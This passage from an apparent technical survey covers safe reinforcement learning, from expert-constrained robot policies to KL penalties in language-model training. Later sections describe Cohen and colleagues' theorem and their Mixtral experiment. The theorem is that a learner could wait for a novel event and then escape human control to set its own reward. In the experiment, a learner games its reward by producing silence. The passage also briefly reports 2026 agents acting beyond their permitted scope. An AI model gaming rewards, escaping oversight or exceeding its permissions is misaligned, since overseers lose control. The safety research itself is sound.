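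The expert contributes a term proportional to (a − μ_E)/σ_E² to the gradient of the training objective. For an action 0.3 from the expert's mean, this ratio is 0.3, 30 and 300 at variances of 1, 0.01 and 0.001 respectively. Rudner and colleagues prove that the gradient grows without bound as the expert's variance approaches zero. The penalty then pulls the learner towards the network's predicted mean, and the reward has little influence.

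To test this, they gave a reference policy whose mean action achieved 60% of the best possible performance constant variances of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. On three simulated walking and running tasks, smaller variances made the penalty and the gradients explode, and the learner's returns fell or collapsed. Variances below 0.001 produced numbers too large for the computer to handle. The expert's mean was the same throughout, so the falsely low variance alone caused these failures.

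Several obvious fixes failed to fully prevent the fitted expert policy's variance from collapsing away from the demonstrations. All the fitted networks in the comparisons already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, which prevents overflow but still allows the variance to be as low in unfamiliar states as in familiar ones. Rewarding the network for keeping its variance high during fitting still left more variance near the demonstrations than away from them, the reverse of what is needed. Averaging several networks prevented the collapse only in some regions.

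Their remedy is a *Gaussian process*, which predicts an action for a new state by combining the demonstrated actions, giving more weight to those from similar states. The variance of its prediction is lower near demonstrations and stays at a fixed level where there are none nearby. The method is *non-parametric*, meaning it keeps the demonstrations instead of compressing them into a fixed number of network weights.

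With 25 demonstrations of the door task, the learner reached a stable success rate of 90% within 100,000 interactions. AWAC, the strongest earlier method, needed four times as many interactions. The most informative comparison gave every reference policy the same mean, which opened the door about 80% of the time by itself, and changed only the variance. The trained learner succeeded nearly 100% of the time with the Gaussian process's variance, but at most 20% of the time with variances from neural networks, far below the policy it started from.

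Limiting how far the learner departs from the expert adds computing time. On a simulated running task, it lengthened a round of training from 12 seconds to 16 with 1,000 recorded steps, and to 47 with 15,000. The learner did just as well on that task with one demonstration as with fifteen, so the smaller set may often be enough.

The remedy lets the learner depart widely from the expert in states the expert never visited. Rudner and colleagues count this as an advantage because it encourages exploration, but their experiments measured reward and success in simulators, not harm. On a real robot, a designer may want the most caution in unfamiliar states, and a loose limit provides none. The overconfident network is no safer, since it keeps the learner close to a guess about what the expert would do.

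### Limits in proportion to the expert's probability

A KL penalty applies to the whole distribution over actions, and a large enough estimated value can outweigh it. An alternative is to set bounds on every action separately. Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus (2018), in *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, require that

c_min · π_E(a|s) ≤ π(a|s) ≤ c_max · π_E(a|s)

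If the ratio of the learner's action probabilities to the expert's must stay between 0.5 and 1.5 at each step, the learner can lower or raise the probability of any action by at most half. The argument here for the upper bound is that the value estimates are least accurate for actions the expert seldom takes.

If the records contain N visits to a state, the expert takes action a in about N·π_E(a) of them. The standard error of that action's average return is the standard deviation of its returns divided by the square root of that number. With 1,000 visits and a standard deviation of 10, an action the expert takes half the time has about 500 trials and a standard error of 0.45, while an action it takes 1% of the time has about 10 trials and a standard error of 3.2. The action with the highest average return is therefore often a rare one whose few recorded returns were high by chance.

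Sarafian and colleagues calculate how much such errors can lower the new policy's performance. Each action contributes a variance proportional to (π − π_E)²/π_E, and summing over actions gives the chi-squared divergence. Raising an action's probability by ten percentage points contributes fifty times as much variance if the expert takes it 1% of the time as if the expert takes it half the time. A total variation limit treats the two changes alike. The ratio band keeps each of these terms small.

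The best policy inside the band is easy to compute. The algorithm first gives each action its minimum probability, then distributes the rest in order of estimated value, filling each action to its maximum. With bounds of 0.5 and 1.5, the drone's minimum probabilities are 35% for the slow route, 15% for the fast route and 0.5 in a million for the dive, which leaves 50% to distribute. The dive has the highest estimated value, so its probability is raised first, but only to 1.5 in a million. The fast route then rises to 45%, and the slow route takes the rest, ending at 55%. The dive's estimated value affects only its place in the order, so a faulty reward of 20 million would do no more damage than one of 20.

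To test the ratio band, Sarafian and colleagues used recordings of people playing four Atari games, roughly 1,000 episodes of each. They trained a network to imitate the players' average behaviour, then improved on it under different limits. The total variation limit of 0.25 allowed every policy that the ratio band allowed, and some others. PPO's limit discourages large changes in probability ratios.

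| Game | Imitation alone | Ratio band (0.5 to 1.5) | Total variation limit | PPO's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,519 | 1,550 | 1,352 | 1,528 |
| Q*bert | 8,562 | 12,123 | 5,089 | 14,089 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,761 | 2,379 | 390 | 388 |
| Space Invaders | 678 | 709 | 573 | 547 |

Only the ratio band beat imitation in all four games, though in two of them the gain was under 5%. The total variation limit made play worse in every game. PPO's limit came out ahead on Q*bert but lost most of the score on Montezuma's Revenge. It behaved much like a ratio band from 0 to 2, and Sarafian and colleagues conclude that the lower bound matters as well as the upper one. Without a lower bound above 0, a few unlucky trials can remove a good action altogether.

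The case for a band is stronger when the expert is good. In a simple problem with two options, Sarafian and colleagues compared the band with switching to whichever option had the higher average reward in the records. Switching did better when the old policy mostly chose the worse option, but the band was safer when the old policy mostly chose the better one, because switching could then gain little and lose a lot.

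They also used the band to train game-playing programs from scratch, but placed it around the current policy, which made it a trust region. With an upper bound of 2, an action's probability can rise from one in a million to more than one half in nineteen updates. They then mixed in the greedy choice with a weight of 10% to help actions recover from near-zero probability. This helped learning, but it would break a safety guarantee based on the ratio, because the learner could take the action with the highest estimate at least a tenth of the time, however rare that action had been.

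### Departing only where there are enough trials

A ratio band applies the same factors to every action, however often the action has been tried. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) instead makes the limit depend on the number of trials. Its method, SPIBB, learns from a fixed set of records that the expert policy produced. The designer picks a threshold N. If the records contain fewer than N trials of an action in a state, the learner copies the expert's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least N trials.

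Suppose 1,000 recorded drone flights include 700 on the slow route, 300 on the fast route and no dives, and the threshold is 10. SPIBB keeps the probability of a dive at one in a million and assigns the rest to the fast route. The drone gains the whole improvement with no extra crashes. No penalty weight could achieve this, and the ratio band allowed the fast route on only 45% of flights. Counting trials protects the learner from small samples but not from a wrong reward. If the records included ten dives, each with the faulty score of 20, SPIBB would choose the dive every time.

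Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy performs no worse than the expert minus a margin ζ:

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ) − G

V_max is the largest possible return, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and G is the new policy's estimated gain over the expert. The first experiment had 25 states, 4 actions, a largest possible return of 1 and a discount of 0.95. For a threshold of 10 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 181. This is far larger than any possible return, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that threshold. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million trials, so any confidence in thresholds of 10 or 20 has to come from experiments.

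In the first of Laroche and colleagues' experiments, a program moved through a five-by-five grid where a quarter of its moves went in the wrong direction. The expert scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. The researchers generated new records and trained on them, repeated this 100,000 times, and measured both the overall average and the average of the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning from the records beat the expert on average, but its worst runs were catastrophic, sometimes even with a great deal of data. The expert took some actions so rarely that even large sets of records held only one or two trials of them, and a lucky result could mislead the learner. SPIBB matched or beat the expert in nearly every setting.

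On randomly generated tasks, the quality of the expert affected the results much as it had in the two-option problem. When the expert was poor, ordinary learning was better and safer, and SPIBB was too cautious when data were scarce. All the competing methods performed much worse than the expert in their worst runs when the expert was very good.

In most real tasks, states never repeat exactly, so a program can't just count how often an action was tried in each state. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues gave each recorded trial of an action partial credit based on how close its state was to the current one, then added up the credits. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning did worse than the expert on average. SPIBB improved the average with a threshold as low as 1, but improved the worst 10% of runs only when the threshold was at least 8. The method's safety depends on how closeness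 is measured, because an action that is safe in one state may be dangerous in another that looks similar.

A variant lets the learner reduce the probability of a rarely tried action but never increase it. It has no proof of safety, but in most of the experiments it was safer and performed better than the original rule. The expert's rare actions were usually worse than its common ones, so dropping them helped. When the records came from random behaviour instead, the original rule did slightly better. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) reports that, with a threshold of 10, a softened form of the rule improved on SPIBB in both safety and average performance.

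All of this concerns learning from a fixed dataset. If a learner used SPIBB while gathering new experience, it would try unfamiliar actions no more often than the expert does. If the expert takes an action once in a thousand visits to a state, the learner would need about 10,000 visits to try it ten times. The variant could drop such an action after one bad result and never try it again. Laroche and colleagues describe their approach as pessimistic, and say that a learner that gathers data in several rounds may do better to keep exploring these actions.

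### Experts that are poor or unsafe

The methods so far assume that the expert's behaviour is worth preserving. A driver's habits in one car may be a useful start in another but break its safety limits. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, designed an algorithm called SPACE for experts that may exceed the cost budget. Each update has three steps:

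1. The learner improves its reward within a trust region around its current policy.
2. If the result is too far from the expert, the algorithm *projects* it, moving it to the nearest policy whose total discounted KL divergence from the expert is at most h.
3. The algorithm projects that policy onto the set of policies that stay within the cost budget.

Because the cost projection comes last, safety takes priority over resemblance to the expert. The allowed distance h starts small and grows during training when the last update raised the cost or lowered the reward. If the cost rose, the expert may be unsafe and every policy near it over budget. If the reward fell, staying close to the expert may be limiting the learner's performance. In the experiments, h grew by v(J_c − d)², where J_c is the learner's expected cost, d is the budget and v is a constant. With v = 0.1 and a budget of 5, h grows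 by 1.6 when the learner's cost is 9 and by 0.025 when it is 5.5.

This schedule suits an unsafe expert better than a safe one. If the expert is well within the budget and the learner's cost rises because it has moved away from the expert, the schedule still widens the region around the expert, and only the third step pulls the learner back. The schedule also gives no extra distance to a learner exactly on budget, even if its reward is falling.

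Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on two simulated robot tasks, two traffic-control tasks and a car race in which the learner could brake at most five times. The expert for the race came from a human player's recorded driving and earned very little reward. The competing methods were CPO and a related projection algorithm, each with an added penalty for distance from the expert. The penalty's weight either stayed fixed or faded over time. SPACE was the only method that met the constraints in every task, and it came within the limits at least twice as fast as the others. On average it earned 40% more reward than they did, with a tenth of the violations. In the traffic grid it finished with less reward than its competitors, but they were still breaking the limits.

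The competing penalties had a weight of 1 in every task. Since the right weight depends on the scale of the rewards, tuning it for each task might have narrowed the gap. The comparison with a fixed h doesn't have this problem. In one of the robot tasks, letting h grow produced 2.3 times as much reward as keeping it constant.

Yang and colleagues also compared an expert that incurred almost no cost with one that earned more reward but exceeded the cost limit. SPACE ended within the limit with both experts. The high-reward expert sped up learning at first. The low-cost expert sped it up later, because a learner that starts well within the limit can explore more before reaching it.

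SPACE's guarantees are weaker than its design suggests. The proof covers only a simplified problem with convex constraint sets, where it shows that the algorithm settles at a point where small changes bring no further gain. It does not guarantee that h will grow enough to allow the best policy. In practice, SPACE reduces violations during training, but an update can still go over budget because each projection replaces the true limits with straight-line approximations around the current policy.

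Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Correction from Baseline*, separate skill from safety altogether. One agent, or an existing controller, pursues reward and ignores danger. A second agent stays as close to the first as it can while meeting a safety constraint:

minimize D(π_S ‖ π_B) subject to a required level of safety

Here π_B is the policy of the first agent, which ignores danger, and π_S is the policy of the second. D is a distance between the two policies. If the shortest path for a robot arm runs through an obstacle, the second agent should follow the first agent's path except for a detour around the obstacle. The weight on safety starts at zero and rises while the safety constraint is unmet, so the second agent learns to copy the first before it learns to meet the constraint. During training, each action has a 50% chance of coming from the first agent. Zhang and colleagues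 say they aim for a policy that is safe when training ends, not for safety during training.

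## Language models held close to a reference model

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model to predict text that people wrote, and usually fine-tune it on examples of good replies. They may then improve it by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for departing from a *reference model*, typically the model before reinforcement learning. The mathematics is the same as for the delivery drone, but the reference model only imitates the people whose behaviour the developers trust, and a learner can exploit flaws in the imitation.

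### A penalty on every token

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to give the preferred reply a higher score. For a prompt x, the language model π then learns to maximize

E_{y ~ π} [ r(x, y) ] − α KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here y is a complete reply, r is the reward model's score, π_ref is the reference model and α is the penalty weight, usually written as β in papers on language models. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reference is most often the model fine-tuned to follow instructions, but can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning.

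A program can't sum over all possible replies, so it estimates the divergence from the replies the learner writes. For each token, it takes ln π − ln π_ref, where π is the learner's probability for the token and π_ref is the reference model's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the reward usually arrives at the end of the reply, while the penalty applies to each token. With a weight of 0.1, a token that the learner chooses half the time and the reference model 5% of the time adds a penalty of 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. If the two probabilities were swapped, the learner would gain 0.23, but its expected penalty can't be negative.

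The main purpose of holding the learner close to the reference model is to limit *over-optimization*, in which a learner raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who built a "real" reward and a simpler proxy that agreed closely with it on the reference model's behaviour. As training on the proxy moved the learner farther from the reference model, the real reward rose and then fell roughly along a parabola, so going twice as far as the best point would lose about the whole gain.

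The penalty also keeps the best policy from giving all its probability to the highest-scoring replies, however strange they are. As with the drone, that policy multiplies each reference probability by e^{r/α} and rescales the results to sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), by Korbak, Perez and Buckley, treats the reference model as a prior belief about good text and the reward as evidence that updates it.

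A poor estimator can undermine the penalty. The popular K3 estimator replaces the logarithm with ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ = π_ref/π for the chosen token. Its average is correct, but its gradient, which training follows, is wrong. For example, if a token has a probability of 0.1% under the learner and 10% under the reference model, then ρ = 100. K3 raises the token's log-probability with a weight of ρ − 1 = 99, whereas the correct weight is ln ρ, about 4.6. Averaged over fresh samples from the learner, K3's gradient is that of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence in the opposite order, which barely restrains behaviour that is rare for the reference model.

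In its paper on the model *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI found that these oversized pushes made training unstable. It multiplies K3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it, which restores the correct gradient. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a model trained on mathematics with a weight of 0.1 did better with every method that had a correct gradient than with K3 added directly to the training loss.

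### Recipes that keep, weaken or drop the penalty

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to use the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University, drops it. The paper argues that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction isn't necessary. DAPO also has no reward model for the learner to exploit, because a rule scores each answer to a mathematics problem +1 if it matches the known answer and −1 if it doesn't.

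Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) likewise argues that the policy diverges substantially even with the penalty, and adds that keeping a copy of the reference model takes too much computation. *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the need for the penalty depends on where the reward comes from. A learned reward model is reliable only for text like its training data, and the penalty keeps the learner near such text. If a program can check the answers, the penalty may only hold back learning.

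DAPO removed the penalty and raised a model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to 50, compared with 30 for the standard algorithm. In its step-by-step comparison, the gains are attributed to five other changes, and the removal of the penalty isn't tested separately. The result shows that a model can train well without the penalty, but not that removing it helped. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four other works that report better performance without it.

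These are mostly arguments about performance. If developers rely on the reference model for safety, a learner moving far from it is a reason for concern. DAPO still uses clipping, which discourages raising a token's probability more than 28% above its value in the policy that generated the latest batch of replies. But this trust region moves with the learner, so it doesn't hold the learner near its starting point.

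DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps the penalty in its objective but varies its strength by subject. Its developers found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. *Euston* (2026), a smaller project that trained a model to judge mathematical statements true or false, used a weight of 0.001. A weight this low lets the model move far from the reference, so the developers also tested whether it had kept its general abilities.

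Developers sometimes keep the penalty for moving away from the reference model even when answers can be checked. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses it to limit drift and stabilize training on scarce data. But the reference can be a moving average of the learner's recent versions, in which case it follows the learner instead of holding it near a fixed point.

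*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the penalty a standard component. Its version compares the learner with the reference model only on correct replies. This preserves a variety of correct solutions but does not limit what the learner does when it is wrong.

Cohen and colleagues claim in their paper's abstract that all current cutting-edge language models have a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model. By the time the paper appeared at a conference in July 2025, DAPO and Magistral had dropped the penalty. It is also hard to survey what laboratories do because, as DAPO's developers complain, reports on leading reasoning models leave out key training details. The paper's argument therefore concerns developers who keep the penalty and rely on it for safety.

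### Close to the imitation, far from the people

Training a model to predict what trusted people write makes KL(π_E‖π_ref) small, where π_E is those people's policy, and the penalty keeps KL(π‖π_ref) small. For safety, the developers would want KL(π‖π_E) to be small too. But it can be large even when the other two are small, because KL divergence doesn't obey the *triangle inequality*, the rule for ordinary distances that two points close to a third must be close to each other.

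Cohen and colleagues prove this with a single yes-or-no choice. Suppose the people never delete a user's files without permission, but the reference model deletes them in 0.5% of cases. Then KL(π_E‖π_ref) is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nat, so the reference model looks like an excellent imitation of the people. A learner that copies the reference model exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people. If deletion earned a reward, a budget of 1 nat would let the learner delete files in about 30% of cases.

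More training data would remove this gap in familiar situations, because a better imitator would give deletion a lower probability. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns new situations, where even an ideal imitator has to remain unsure of what the people would do. The neural networks that imitated robot demonstrations, by contrast, were falsely certain in unfamiliar states.

### Why a careful imitator leaves room for bad behaviour

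The ideal imitator in the theorem makes *Bayesian* predictions. It gives each of many models of the people a prior weight, then raises or lowers the weights according to how well each model predicted the people's past actions. Its forecast is the weighted average of the models' forecasts. Cohen and colleagues use *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized version that includes every computable model and gives a program of length L bits a prior weight of 2^−L, so short programs start with much more weight than long ones.

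Now consider an event E that has never happened before, such as the first time a clock shows a particular date. Let π* be a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward after E. The proof bounds the cost of switching to π*:

1. Take any program that models the people, and write a second program that makes the same predictions until E and then predicts the actions of π*. The second program needs some extra length, Δ bits, to describe the event and to find π*.
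2. The second program's prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the first one's. Both have made identical predictions so far, so no record from before E can change this ratio.
3. The same holds for every program in the imitator. Together, the modified programs hold at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the total weight when E happens.
4. The imitator therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that π* gives it. The logarithm of the ratio is never more than Δ ln 2, so KL(π*‖π_ref) is at most Δ ln 2 nats.

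If Δ were 20 bits, switching to π* would use at most 13.9 nats of the learner's budget over the rest of the episode, however long it lasts. Over 10,000 tokens, that averages at most 0.0014 nat per token. The learner can also imitate people until E happens and keep its budget for afterwards.

The extra length Δ has four parts: a description of the reward function, a description of E, a number that sets how much reward π* must earn, and a fixed amount of code to search for such a policy. None of them depends on how safe the people are. A policy that the people would never follow may still have a small Δ if a short program can find it.

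More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that the imitator has not seen. After a thousand days of behaviour, day one million is still new to the imitator, even though it can be described in a few words. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

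This is dangerous if very high reward comes from bad behaviour. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could secure the maximum reward permanently by escaping human control and setting its own reward. The goal of maximising total reward is simple to describe, so a careful imitator can't rule out a policy that pursues it. A limit on total variation would do no better, since every increase in probability would go to the actions that maximise reward.

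The theorem shows that such a policy exists within a certain KL budget, not that training would find it. A search program with a description of the reward might well take 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of ordinary computer text, which would make the bound 693 nats. A limit of 10 or 20 nats might therefore still exclude the policy. The actual KL divergence could be far below the bound, but nobody has calculated it for a real language model. Solomonoff induction cannot be run, though Cohen and colleagues regard it as the limit that increasingly careful predictors approach.

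### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. They set up a written conversation in which the learner wrote a teacher's lines and the unmodified Mixtral base model wrote a student's. The base model also served as the reference. After each student reply, a separate program rated how positive the tone was on a scale from 0 to 1, and the learner received this rating as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

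They first tried the usual constant penalty per token, but couldn't find a weight that worked. Once the learner found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty heavy enough to prevent this kept the learner from making any progress. They therefore built a strict limit on divergence from the reference model into the network. At each token, the learner sets how much of its remaining divergence budget to use, and the program mixes the learner's proposal with the reference model's distribution in the proportion that produces that divergence. The budget rose gradually during training to 10 or 20 nats per episode.

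When the limit on KL divergence from the reference model was 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student replied with nothing. The rating program treated an empty reply as neutral and scored it 0.5. Empty exchanges still earned a higher total reward because they were short, so more of them fit into an episode. If a normal exchange took 40 tokens and scored a perfect 1, six would fit, for a total of 6. If an empty exchange took 8 tokens, 32 would fit, for a total of 16. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more exchanges in. With a limit of 10 nats, it couldn't change the spacing or ensure that every reply was empty, but it still used almost all of the 10 nats to move the conversation towards silence.

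Most of the learner's divergence from the base model came in the first few replies. After several empty replies, the base model gives a higher probability to another one, so staying silent adds little divergence. This resembles the proof, where switching adds to the divergence only once. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode length without raising the total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20, even though the average divergence per token had halved.

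If a learner within 10 nats of a reference model always behaves in some way, the reference model must behave that way at least once in e^10 episodes, or about once in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that human teachers would repeatedly respond to a student's apologetic remarks with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. The learner was therefore probably more than 10 nats from human teachers, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the model that imitated them.

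GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It judged the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of comparisons and the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%. It also judged the base model's teacher more complex or unpredictable than the 10-nat teacher in 71% of comparisons and the 20-nat teacher in 96%.

The experiment doesn't test the theorem's central claim. In the proof, the harmful policy is simple because a short program can search for whatever maximizes reward. Silence is simple for a different reason, so the result doesn't show that language models leave room for reward-seeking plans in general. Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator, and the conversations contained no unprecedented event for the learner to wait for. Nobody measured the learner's distance from real teachers. Cohen and colleagues also did only seven training runs, and they discarded one of the four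 at 10 nats because its learner earned much less reward than the others.

### An imitator that assumes the worst

Cohen and colleagues propose using a *pessimistic imitator*, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda introduced in 2022, as the reference model. The imitator ranks its models of the people it imitates by their current weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction q of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then assigns each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

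Suppose an assistant can answer a request, decline it or delete a file, and the imitator keeps three models:

| Model of the people | Weight | Answer | Decline | Delete | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| B | 0.3 | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| C | 0.1 | 60% | 20% | 20% | – |
| Bayesian average | | 81% | 17% | 2% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 60% | 10% | 0% | 30% |

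If deleting files earns reward, a learner can raise the probability of deletion above the 2% that the Bayesian average gives it. The pessimistic imitator gives deletion zero probability, so with it as the reference, any chance of deletion would make the KL divergence infinite.

The guarantee assumes that one of the imitator's models, μ, describes the people exactly. As long as the imitator keeps μ, its probability ν(a) for any action a can't exceed μ(a), because ν(a) is the lowest among the kept models. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

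KL(π‖ν) = E_π [ ln(π/ν) ] ≥ E_π [ ln(π/μ) ] = KL(π‖μ)

A learner within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the people, even though KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. If the people would never take some action, a learner with any finite KL limit won't take it either.

It remains to show that the imitator is unlikely to discard μ. The proof uses the ratio of the probability that the Bayesian average assigned to the people's record to the probability that μ assigned to it. If the people act as μ predicts, this ratio behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and never has the odds in their favour, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The current weight of μ is its prior weight w divided by this ratio, so with probability at least 1 − δ the weight always stays above δw. Since all the weights add up to at most 1, μ then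 always passes the test if the designer chooses q below δw.

The drawback is that the imitator has to keep very unlikely models. If μ takes 100 bits to write down and the designer accepts a 1% chance of failure, q must be below about 8 × 10^−33. Any model with even this much weight can block an action, so the imitator may often ask for help. In an extreme case, it gives every action a probability of zero, which leaves the learner unable to act.

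Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cubes of the help probabilities have a finite sum over all time, so the help probability must shrink towards zero, but it may shrink slowly. For example, the theorem allows a probability of t^−0.34 at step t, which would mean about 14,000 requests in the first million steps. Other agents also defer to a mentor when they are uncertain, but Cohen and colleagues say that only theirs has a proof that its probabilities stay below the demonstrator's.

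Nobody can run the pessimistic imitator as defined, because it would have to keep track of every computable model. A developer could instead train several networks and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns to each action. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every important possibility. If every network assigns too high a probability to the same action, the lowest one is too high as well. Current language models learn to predict text as accurately as possible on average, and no leading model uses this kind of pessimism.

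Even a practical version would limit what the learner could achieve. People can recognize a cure for a disease without knowing how to find one, and finding it may require steps they would never take. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and aim for performance that is somewhat better than human and not catastrophic. The guarantee also does not protect against harmful actions the people themselves take.

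### The case for keeping an ordinary penalty

Staying close to an ordinary reference model still rules out much bad behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference model as a source of fluency, instruction-following and a sense of which replies are reasonable. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) warns that maximizing a reward model's score alone can produce degenerate text and destroy variety. According to *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), removing the penalty for moving away from the reference model is often unwise because an unconstrained model tends to drift into incoherent text, though the penalty can also keep the model from reaching the best policy.

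Cohen and colleagues' own experiment gives the penalty some support. The judge preferred the 10-nat teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 82.3% of comparisons, so a tighter KL limit did less damage. The theorem also concerns an ideal imitator and a very capable learner. A weaker learner may never find the harmful policy that incurs little penalty, while developers already face the problem of incoherent text.

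Fluent text can describe or carry out a harmful plan. For an agent that operates a computer, a command to delete a file may look as ordinary as a command to copy one. A few unusual choices can also change the outcome of a long task. A penalty for departing from the reference model may therefore keep every sentence natural but do little to prevent a harmful plan.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that agents in training or test runs had acted outside their permitted scope, in some cases breaking into the systems of outside organizations. These incidents alone don't show whether a KL penalty would have helped, because that would depend on the penalty's strength and on how unlikely the actions were under the reference model.

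The penalty also can't always stop over-optimization without blocking further improvement. *ARMOR* (2026) tested it at the stage of training where over-optimization begins, using the best model so far as the reference. Training became stable only when the penalty was so strong that the learner could barely change and no longer explored enough to improve. Weaker penalties had another problem, because KL(π‖π_ref) penalizes the learner for writing replies to which the reference model assigns low probability, but not for abandoning good replies that the reference model would have given.

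## Stopping the learner or returning control to the expert

A penalty for departing from the expert works through training, so it can make dives rarer in later flights but can't interrupt one that has already begun. A program can instead monitor the learner during the episode and intervene when the learner leaves familiar states or approaches danger. The program may end the episode or switch control to the expert policy, which then serves as a *fallback*.

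Methods differ in what makes them stop the learner or return control to the expert. Some check the state the learner has reached, some check the action it is about to take, and some intervene only after it has done a little harm. A method can also track the expected cost so far, or request help when it is uncertain.

### Small changes around known behaviour

PI-SRL, an algorithm that García and Fernández published in 2012, checks the state. It needs a teacher, meaning a controller that does the task safely but far from optimally. The program keeps a memory of *cases*, each consisting of a state, the action to take there and an estimate of the state's value. When the learner reaches a state s, the program looks for the stored state s_i at the smallest distance

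d(s, s_i) = √( Σ_j (s_j − s_ij)² )

where j runs over the numbers that describe a state, such as height, speed and tilt. If the smallest distance is at most a threshold θ, the state counts as known and the learner has a stored action to work from. Otherwise the teacher acts.

In the helicopter task, recording everything the teacher did for 100 episodes filled the memory with 600,000 cases, but a program that copied them crashed continually. Each lookup returned an action slightly different from the teacher's. These errors carried the helicopter into states unlike the recorded ones, where the nearest case was a poor guide.

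PI-SRL lets its copy of the teacher's policy act while it is still recording the teacher's actions. In known states, the copy uses the stored action. In unknown states, the teacher acts, and the program stores that action as a new case. The memory then covers the states that the copy's own errors lead to. When the memory is full, the program deletes the least-used cases.

Exploration begins once the copy flies well. In a known state, the program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the stored action. If the noise takes the helicopter into an unknown state, the teacher flies until the helicopter is back in a known one. After the episode, the program updates its memory only if the total reward came close to the best so far. It can then replace stored actions with noisy versions and add cases for new states, so the known region grows gradually.

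García and Fernández call σ the risk parameter. At zero, the learner never leaves the known region and discovers nothing. A larger σ leads to more discoveries and more accidents. Gaussian noise has no upper limit. A single control departs from its stored value by more than 3σ on about 0.27% of steps, so about 24% of 100-step episodes contain at least one such departure. To limit departures larger than δ to 1% of these episodes, the designer has to set σ to about a quarter of δ.

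The effect of the threshold θ depends on the units of measurement. If θ is 0.5, a state counts as known when the drone is 0.4 metres higher than in the nearest case, and also when it is tilted 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) further. The method assumes that nearby states require similar actions, and García and Fernández chose tasks where Euclidean distance had already worked for other researchers.

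García and Fernández report that PI-SRL safely improves on its teachers. They couldn't compare its exploration with the best possible exploration, which is unknown for all four of their tasks. Their later paper, *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019), combines a teacher's advice with the reuse of existing policies.

### Ending the episode outside the expert's states

An emergency stop ends the episode without handing control to the expert. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) proposes stopping the learner when it leaves a *support set* drawn around the states that an expert visits. Rewards in this setup lie between 0 and 1, so losing all further reward is the harshest penalty available, and the learner learns to stay inside the set. A person can trigger the stop with a button, or a program can derive the support set from recordings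 of the expert, such as videos, without knowing which actions the expert took.

To do so, the program estimates h(s), the fraction of expert episodes that visit state s at least once. It then removes the states with the lowest h(s) for as long as the removed values add up to no more than an allowance ξ. If J(π_E) is the expert's expected reward, J(π̂) is that of the best policy inside the support set, and an episode lasts H steps, then

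J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ H · Σ_{removed s} h(s) ≤ ξH

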